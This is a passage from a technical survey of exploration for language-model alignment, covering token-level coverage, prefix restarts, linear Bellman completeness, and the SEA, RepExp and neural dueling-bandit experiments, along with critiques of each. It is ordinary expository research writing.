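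So 583 is within $3\varepsilon$ of the best response. By the same steps, every response of $L$ tokens is within $L\varepsilon$ of the best one of that length. With a million rounds and $\varepsilon=0.001$, every 20-token response is within 0.02 of the best, and a learner that chose tokens blindly would have regret of order $L\sqrt T$, which is no worse than EOFUL's guarantee. If $\varepsilon$ is larger, the proofs add $\varepsilon$ to the regret in every round, so the total grows in proportion to $T$.

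### What happened on real text

Shin and colleagues tested DDMC on two public datasets: TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods, and HH-RLHF, a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. They computed embeddings by averaging the last-layer hidden states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then grouped pairs of equal-length partial texts by how many tokens each pair shared at the end. The average distance between a pair's embeddings fell as the number of shared tokens rose, and it fell more steeply on HH-RLHF.

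DDMC has to hold for every pair, but an average can fall even when many pairs violate it. The utility was also artificial. With all 4,096 entries of $\theta$ set to 1, it was the sum of an embedding's coordinates and had nothing to do with whether an answer was true or helpful. For example, "two pills" and "ten pills" could easily have similar sums.

Averaging hidden states also produces some of the effect by itself. If a shared token had the same hidden state in both texts, appending it to two ten-token texts would shrink the distance between their averages to 10/11 of the original, regardless of what readers thought of the longer texts. In practice, hidden states depend on the earlier tokens, so the effect is less exact, but averaging still biases the measurement towards the paper's conclusion.

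The test of EOFUL also used an artificial utility. Responses were 30 tokens long, and EOFUL chose each token from the 15 most likely. EOFUL's regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, though it converged more slowly in some other runs. By round 10,000, its responses often began with the same words as those of a greedy learner given the true $\theta$.

The sample outputs also suggest that greedy choice could be far from optimal. In one late round, the greedy learner with the true $\theta$ had a utility of −2.99, while a comparison method with a deliberately wrong $\theta$ produced garbled characters with a listed utility of 56.36. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that greedy decoding isn't always optimal.

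### Features that predict the future

A more direct way to guide the next token is to assume that the features of a partial response already indicate how well it can end. Foster and colleagues make this assumption for the value $W$. The best policy chooses each token with probability

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\beta\big),\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+W(sa).$$

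$Q$ is the regularised value of choosing token $a$ after text $s$. If, at each position, $Q$ is a linear function of known features plus a term that does not depend on $a$, the best policy is a next-token model with a linear layer on top.

The learner can then use *token-level coverage*, the largest ratio of the target's probability for a single next token to the base model's. In the earlier 200-token example, token-level coverage can be as low as 1.1, even though sequence-level coverage is at least 190 million. A learner that accepts or rejects each token separately needs one or two draws per position, or a few hundred for the whole response.

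Their algorithm, a multi-turn version of SpannerSampling, fits a policy for each position, working from the last to the first. At each position, it collects a small set of partial responses that cover the relevant feature directions, but it requests rewards only for complete responses. The number of rewards is polynomial in the number of features, the length and the required accuracy, and the number of draws is polynomial in these and in token-level coverage. Neither number depends on the size of the vocabulary, so a single "token" could be a longer passage, such as one lemma in a proof. Foster and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept because its polynomial bounds are much worse than SpannerSampling's.

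The value of a partial response may not be linear even when the reward is. This value is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the base model's completions, which weights high-reward completions much more heavily than their probability alone would. With $\beta=0.1$, a partial response with two equally likely completions has a value of 0.93 if their rewards are 0 and 1, but 0.5 if both rewards are 0.5, although the average reward is the same.

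The assumption also excludes the hardest earlier examples. Suppose the base model chooses each of 20 tokens at random from two options, and only one of the $2^{20}$ possible responses is good. For a target that nearly always gives the good response, sequence-level coverage is about a million, while token-level coverage is at most 2. In Proposition 3.3, every partial response has an embedding of zero, so the learner can't benefit from the low token-level coverage. If values were linear, the features would have to distinguish the right first token from the wrong one, and the learner could use them to find the good response token by token. Someone would first have to build such features, and by Du and colleagues' lower bound they would have to be very accurate.

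### Restarting from a chosen prefix

The multi-turn algorithm has to return to a partial response and draw the next token again. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (Rege, 2026) shows that this ability alone can make an exponential difference.

His main example is a hidden path, a single secret sequence of tokens. As long as the text follows the path, the base model gives the next correct token a slightly higher probability than the others. After one wrong token, the model chooses uniformly at random, so its choices no longer provide any information about the path. A learner that always starts from the prompt has to follow the whole path by luck before it can learn anything about the last step.

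A learner that can restart from a prefix can build the response one token at a time instead of relying on luck. It draws the first token many times and keeps the most frequent one, then does the same for the second token after that prefix, and so on. The table assumes ten possible tokens, with the correct one appearing half the time, and allows the restarting learner a 5% chance of error.

| Path length | Fresh responses needed, at least | Single-token draws with restarts |
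|---|---|---|
| 20 | 175,000 | 1,660 |
| 50 | $2\times10^{14}$ | 4,650 |
| 100 | $2\times10^{29}$ | 10,000 |

When the learner can only draw fresh responses, the lower bound holds even if it sees the model's full probability distribution at every position it visits, because it almost never reaches the informative positions. Once restarts are available, the amount of information matters. Rege constructs another family of models in which the most likely next token is always the same, so the learner gains nothing from seeing it, but can learn the structure from repeated draws or full probabilities.

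The gap carries over to the KL-penalised objective. Rege puts the only reward at the end of a hidden path and leaves the path's final token undetermined. With restarts, the learner recovers the path from the base model and needs one reward query to determine the final token. Without restarts, it needs exponentially many responses from the base model for any fixed number of reward queries. Foster and colleagues' lower bound on draws doesn't rule out this reduction, because it applies to learners that sample only complete responses.

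In this construction, however, the base model's next-token probabilities already favour the rewarded answer at every step but the last. Restarts help the learner find an answer only if these probabilities favour it at least weakly. The restriction to fresh responses also matters less to a developer who has the model's weights and can run it on any prefix than to an outside user whose interface doesn't allow this.

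### Planning with linear functions

Even with good features and unrestricted restarts, the learner has to decide which partial responses to explore. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) gives an algorithm for this that needs an amount of feedback and computation polynomial in the number of features, the number of steps and the required accuracy. The algorithm allows random starting states and noisy rewards, but each action must have a predictable result, as appending a token does.

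An earlier method for the same setting, by Wu and colleagues (2025), relied on a subroutine that finds the best feature vector over all states and actions. For text, that would mean searching every partial response. The new algorithm only needs to find the best action in a given state, which it can do by checking each token in the vocabulary. It builds, position by position, a small set of policies whose features span all the directions that any policy can reach. An earlier algorithm by Golowich and Moitra (2024) needed computation that grows exponentially with the number of actions, which would make it impractical for any real vocabulary.

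Mhammedi and colleagues prove this for general decision problems with numerical rewards and no KL penalty, and they rely on a strong assumption called *linear Bellman completeness*. It requires that, for any linear function of the features at the next position, the value of choosing the token that maximizes it is linear in the features at the current position.

The maximum of linear functions is often not linear. Suppose the current text has a single feature $z$, and the two possible next tokens change it to $z$ or $-z$. The better of the two is worth $|z|$, so texts with $z=0.5$ and $z=-0.5$ both have a value of 0.5, and no multiple of $z$ gives 0.5 for both. For a language model, the value of the best of 50,000 next tokens would have to be linear in the current features for every possible $\theta$, including ones that match nobody's preferences.

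## Experiments with exploration on real language models

In experiments with language models, the learner searches a sample of responses instead of every possible response. It draws this candidate set from a language model, ranks the responses by a score that accounts for uncertainty, and sends the selected ones for feedback.

### What the candidate set leaves out

A learner that chooses from a set of candidate responses can fall short because even the best candidate is worse than the best possible response, or because it fails to pick the best candidate. Preference labels help it pick better, but they improve the candidates only if training on the labels changes the model that generates the candidates.

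The table shows how likely a candidate set is to contain at least one good response. The two sizes come from the main experiments discussed below.

| How often the model gives a good response | 20 candidates | 6,400 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 64% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in a million | 0.002% | 0.6% |

An exploration bonus only ranks the candidate responses, so it can't help if a good response isn't among them. The base model's coverage therefore limits these experiments just as it limits SpannerSampling. Nobody can tell from the results how much this limit hurts performance, because computing the regret would require knowing the best possible response to a real prompt. Researchers instead report win rates against reference answers or the share of questions solved.

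### SEA: 20 candidates and 20 reward heads

One early test was SEA ("sample-efficient alignment"), which Liu and colleagues published in November 2024. SEA uses Thompson sampling, a bandit method from 1933. The learner keeps a collection of plausible reward functions, picks one at random, and chooses the response with the highest reward under that function. The functions differ a lot at first, so the choices vary. As labels accumulate, the functions become more alike, and the learner settles on responses that they all rate highly.

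In SEA, the plausible reward functions are 20 small networks, called heads, on top of one frozen transformer with 0.4 billion parameters. Each head has two hidden layers of 128 units, so its reward isn't linear in the frozen features. The heads start from different random weights, and a regularisation term tied to those starting weights helps keep them diverse.

For each prompt, the learner draws 20 candidates from the current language model, picks a head at random, and takes the candidate with the highest reward under that head. If real users will read the responses, the learner then picks heads at random until one ranks a different candidate highest, and uses that candidate as the opponent, so both responses should be good. If paid annotators will read them, it instead chooses the opponent for which the predicted chance of winning varies most across heads.

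Suppose there are only four heads, and the learner has already chosen response P.

| Possible opponent | P's lead in reward under each head | P's chance of winning under each head |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 52%, 55%, 55%, 57% |
| R | 2, −2, 1, −1 | 88%, 12%, 73%, 27% |
| S | 5, 10, 6, 11 | 99.3%, 99.995%, 99.8%, 99.998% |

With paid annotators, SEA would show P and R. P's estimated lead over S varies even more across the heads than its lead over R, but under every head P is almost certain to beat S, so labeling that pair would add very little information. Zhao and Jun's method avoids such pairs for the same reason.

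SEA also trains the language model partly on synthetic labels. After the first 1,000 samples, about 30% of the training labels come from randomly chosen heads instead of the annotator. This makes the language model more likely to produce responses that some head rates highly, so those responses appear among later candidates. The heads learn only from the annotator's labels.

Liu and colleagues tested the methods on summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, using three Pythia models released in 2023 with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each method could request 50,000 comparisons. A reward model with 8 billion parameters served as the annotator. The summary with the higher score always won, so the comparisons had none of the random errors that Bradley-Terry assumes. The final win rates were based on the same reward model, so they measure how well each method learned to produce summaries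 that score highly on it. People might have rated the summaries differently.

The SEA paper reports that SEA needed 2 to 5 times fewer comparisons than passive online DPO to reach the same win rate, and that its final win rate was higher at all three model sizes. SEA kept its advantage when IPO or SLiC replaced the DPO loss, but in the 1-billion-parameter model the advantage was much larger with DPO.

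SEA beat both XPO and APL at every model size. XPO was slightly better than passive DPO in the smallest model but lost that advantage in the larger ones. APL, which selects pairs using the reward gap implied by the DPO policy, learned much faster than passive DPO in the smallest model and at about the same rate in the largest.

With GPT-4o-mini as the annotator, SEA still did best, but the order of the other methods changed. Passive DPO eventually overtook APL, and XPO finished ahead of passive DPO. All the curves were noisier. The value of XPO and APL therefore seems to depend on the model size and the annotator. XPO's result is also a weak test of its theorem, which assumes that the learner minimises a non-convex loss exactly.

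SEA needs fewer labels because it generates more text. It draws 20 responses for each pair it shows, ten times as many as passive DPO, so 50,000 comparisons require at least a million responses. The extra generation is worthwhile if people provide the labels, but less so if the labels come from a reward model that takes little compute to run.

### Where SEA's advantage comes from

Compared with passive online DPO, SEA adds more candidates, a separate reward model, a selection rule that uses uncertainty, and synthetic labels. Liu and colleagues removed some of these parts in experiments on the 1-billion-parameter model.

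Without synthetic labels, SEA did worse but still beat passive DPO. In another comparison, every agent trained a set of reward heads and used them at test time to choose the best of several responses. The agents that actively selected their training pairs did better than the passive one, so having a reward model doesn't by itself explain the advantage.

Fresh data from the current model also helped. Online training beat offline training for every model size and loss in the main experiments. One agent trained only the reward heads and left the language model unchanged, like the earlier method of Dwaracherla and colleagues. It stopped improving once the heads converged, because its candidates always came from the same model.

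These experiments don't fully separate the effect of using uncertainty from the effect of having 20 candidates to choose from. Passive DPO shows the annotator two random draws. If a learner with a perfect reward model chose the best of 20 draws, that response would on average rank in the top 5% of the language model's output, so training would include better responses even without exploration. None of the reported variants tests this by choosing the two candidates with the highest average reward across heads, ignoring how much the heads differ.

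A comparison of selection rules provides indirect evidence.

| Selection rule | Quality of responses shown during training | Improvement in the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses by Thompson sampling | Best | Slowest |
| One by Thompson sampling, with the most uncertain opponent | Middle | Fastest |
| The most uncertain pair | Worst | Middle |

All three rules choose from the candidates that the current model generates, so the number of candidates doesn't explain the differences. The first rule is best for low regret, and the second is best for learning from few labels.

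An opponent chosen for uncertainty may help because it differs more from the first response, rather than because its label provides more information. Liu and colleagues point out that when both responses are similarly good, the training loss has a smaller gradient, so the model changes less. Testing an agent that pairs its best candidate with a random one would help show how much of the benefit comes from this difference.

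### RepExp: selecting answers that differ

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) first studies selection without training. Its method, RepExp, picks a few answers to check from a large pool of answers to one question. The reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Because the reward is based on correctness rather than preferences, the experiments avoid both annotator noise and lopsided comparisons.

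RepExp builds its features much as DEPO does, by averaging hidden states and randomly projecting the average down to 512 numbers. It then subtracts the pool's mean. The first answer is a random pick. After that, RepExp repeatedly picks the answer with the largest bonus,

$$\phi(x,y)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\phi(x,y),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix plus the sum of $\phi\phi^{\top}$ over the answers already picked. This is the square of the width from linear bandits, but for single answers instead of differences between two.

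Suppose the features have only two dimensions and RepExp has picked an answer with features $(3,0)$. The matrix then has 10 and 1 on its diagonal. Another answer with features $(3,0)$ would have a bonus of 0.9, while one with features $(0,2)$ would have a bonus of 4. RepExp picks the second answer, which has the larger bonus because no previous answer had a component in that direction.

RepExp does not estimate $\theta$ or any other reward function. It favors varied answers and relies on the model to make them plausible. Tuyls and colleagues describe it as a simplified, practical version of SpannerSampling.

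The main measure is how many answers a method picks, on average, before finding a correct one. For most tasks, the pool held 6,400 answers per question. If 63 of these were correct, random picking would take 100 tries on average. With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, RepExp improved on random picking by over 50% on four tasks: the math tasks GSM8K and MATH, the programming task MBPP+, and the arithmetic puzzle Game of 24.

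Both methods choose from the same pool without any training, so the improvement must come from the selection rule. This is clearer evidence for the bonus than SEA provides, although the task is to find a correct answer, not to learn what people prefer.

Averaging the hidden states was more than twice as efficient as using only those of the last or second-to-last token. RepExp has to distinguish different approaches, which affect the whole text, rather than judge which of two answers is right. Averaging can therefore work well even though it dilutes a late error such as a wrong final digit. The result supports averaging as a way to find variety, but not necessarily as a source of features for a linear reward.

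The benefit also depends on the model. The weakest models, such as Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, gained nothing or did worse, while the strongest almost always improved. RepExp also failed to help when the answers were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent answers looked novel without being correct. The largest gains came on hard questions. On the hardest Game of 24 puzzles, RepExp reduced the number of checks for Microsoft's Phi-4 model by a factor of three.

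Tuyls and colleagues acknowledge that this saves checks but not computation. Each model had to generate 32 million answers to the 5,000 test questions in MATH, while checking a mathematical answer takes almost no computation. The saving matters more when checks are expensive. In a preliminary experiment on protein design, random picking took about 240 tries to find a plausible protein, while RepExp took 6.7. The experiment assessed plausibility with a structure-prediction model instead of laboratory tests, so it is unknown whether the saving would carry over to real proteins.

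**Exploring while writing.** A second version of RepExp explores as the model writes, so it doesn't need a large pool of answers. It adds a bonus to the score of each possible next token, favouring tokens that lead to hidden states unlike those in earlier answers. On 200 hard MATH questions, it solved fewer than ordinary sampling with only a few answers per question, but more with over roughly 512 to 640 answers per question, depending on the strength of the bonus. The model has to process every candidate token at each step, so the experiment considered at most 128 candidates per step.

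### Using the bonus during training

Reinforcement learning can make a model's answers less varied. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. A model that always uses one good method may have a high pass@1 but a low pass@256, because it keeps failing on questions where that method doesn't work. In experiments by Tuyls and colleagues, ordinary GRPO did better than the base model for small $k$ but worse for large $k$.

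The training version of RepExp adds the bonus to GRPO's correctness reward. For each question, the model writes eight answers. A correct answer earns 1, and the bonus adds at most 0.01. The features have 32 dimensions, or 128 for the AIME competition problems, instead of 512.

GRPO divides the scores by their spread within the group, so even a bonus of 0.01 can affect training. If all eight answers are correct, their scores differ only in the bonus, and the division magnifies those differences. The model then learns to favour the more unusual correct answers.

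Tuyls and colleagues remove the bonus when all eight answers to a question are wrong, because keeping it made performance worse. The eight rewards are then identical, so the question provides no training signal. A model that solves a question 5% of the time gets all eight answers wrong 66% of the time, and at a success rate of 1% this rises to 92%. The bonus is therefore usually absent for the questions that most need exploration. It can preserve variety among approaches that sometimes succeed, but it can't direct training towards an answer the model hasn't yet found.

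The training version also builds its matrix from only the current group of eight answers, whereas a linear bandit's matrix accumulates information from every round. An answer can therefore earn a large bonus repeatedly, as long as it differs from the others in its group.

Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems and compared RepExp with GRPO and with Unlikeliness, a method that gives larger rewards to correct answers with low probability under the current model. They left out Unlikeliness's other changes to GRPO to compare only the bonuses.

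| Test | RepExp's result |
|---|---|
| MATH and GSM8K | Matched or beat Unlikeliness from about $k=2$ |
| AIME 2024 | Slightly below Unlikeliness until $k=64$, then above it |
| Answers needed to match GRPO's pass@256, all three tests | 3.2 to 13.4 times fewer |
| Answers needed to match Unlikeliness's pass@256, all three tests | 2.1 to 4.1 times fewer |

On AIME 2024, RepExp needed 80 answers to match GRPO's result with 256. However, the test has only 30 questions, and Tuyls and colleagues also used it to choose which version of each trained model to evaluate. The MATH and GSM8K results are more reliable because those experiments used separate questions for choosing the version and for evaluating it. On MATH, each RepExp training step took about 1.37 times as long as a GRPO step.

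GRPO and RepExp both sample eight answers per question and train on answers from the current model, so neither a larger candidate set nor fresh data alone can explain these gains. The main difference between the methods is the bonus, though it also changes which answers the model generates later.

RepExp matched or exceeded the base model's pass@k for large $k$. Tuyls and colleagues also found that its answers were less probable under the base model than GRPO's, which they take as a sign that training did more than strengthen existing behaviour. But the measurement included wrong answers, and unusual wording alone can make an answer improbable. The pass@k results are stronger evidence that the variety is useful.

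### Counts and other measures of novelty

Bai and colleagues (2025) apply count-based exploration to preference training. Because an exact response almost never recurs, they measure novelty with a pseudo-count, which estimates how often the learner has seen similar responses.

The bonus in RepExp is closely related to a count of how often the learner has picked a response. If every response had its own feature, as in an unstructured bandit, a response picked $n$ times would have a bonus of $1/(1+n)$. With shared features, picking one response also lowers the bonus of responses with similar features.

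Song and colleagues (2025) count final outcomes instead, such as the numerical answers to a math question. Tuyls and colleagues point out that this works only when there are few possible outcomes, which rules out essays and most conversations. They think the early evidence for the sample efficiency of count-based preference training and similar methods is promising, but they know of no tests of whether these methods can take a model beyond its existing reasoning abilities. Some of the methods also require additional networks, which complicates training at scale.

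DEPO, from 2026, learns from comparisons, so its setting is closer to the linear dueling bandit than that of RepExp's training version.

### Linear and neural rewards

SEA uses nonlinear reward heads, and RepExp uses the bonus from linear theory without estimating a reward, so neither tests whether rewards are linear. RepExp's success shows that distances between averaged hidden states can identify usefully varied responses. The hidden states could do this even if no weighted sum of their features predicted which answers were correct.

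*Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) directly compares linear and neural rewards, but its main experiments use artificial arms and rewards. Each arm is a list of five random numbers, $z$, and the learner chooses from five arms in each round. The reward is either $10(z^{\top}\theta)^2$ or $\cos(3z^{\top}\theta)$, and simulated annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model.

The algorithm fits a small neural network to the comparisons. It chooses the arm with the highest estimated reward, then an opponent with a high sum of estimated reward and exploration bonus. It only has to pair the leading arm with each of the others, so with 6,400 candidates it would check 6,399 pairs instead of about 20 million.

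The neural methods had lower regret than all the linear ones, whose regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. This was predictable because both reward functions give an arm with features $z$ the same reward as one with features $-z$, while a linear model without a constant term gives them opposite rewards. The experiment shows that a linear learner can fail when its assumption is badly wrong, but not how wrong that assumption is for the embeddings of real responses.

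A follow-up paper, *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Lin and colleagues, 2025), introduces Neural-ADB, which also lets the learner choose the prompt. The paper tests it on synthetic square, sine and cosine rewards, with 10 arms and 20 features. When Neural-ADB chose the opponent optimistically, it had lower average regret than the baselines for all three rewards. Some of the baselines also used neural networks, so the ability to model nonlinear rewards doesn't explain the whole advantage. The paper leaves language-model alignment to future work.

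Applying either algorithm to a language model would require a bonus that takes less memory and computation. Like NeuralUCB, both have one feature per weight of the reward network. The small network in the five-feature experiment has about 2,800 weights, which gives a matrix of about 8 million entries. For a reward model with a billion weights, the matrix would have $10^{18}$ entries. SEA avoids a matrix this large by using 20 heads, and RepExp by using a short summary of the hidden states.

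SEA's setup could be a more useful test of linearity. Liu and colleagues gave the learner a much smaller reward model than the annotator's because human preferences may be too complex for the learner to represent exactly. SEA still improved, so some misspecification was tolerable on this task, but the experiment didn't measure how much misspecification there was.

A researcher could replace the 20 nonlinear heads with linear ones while keeping the frozen network, the candidates and the number of labels the same. If the linear heads did as well, linearity would be a good enough approximation for choosing summaries. If they did worse and more labels didn't close the gap, the likely cause would be misspecification. The test would probably be harder to pass on mathematical answers, where a single digit can make an answer wrong.
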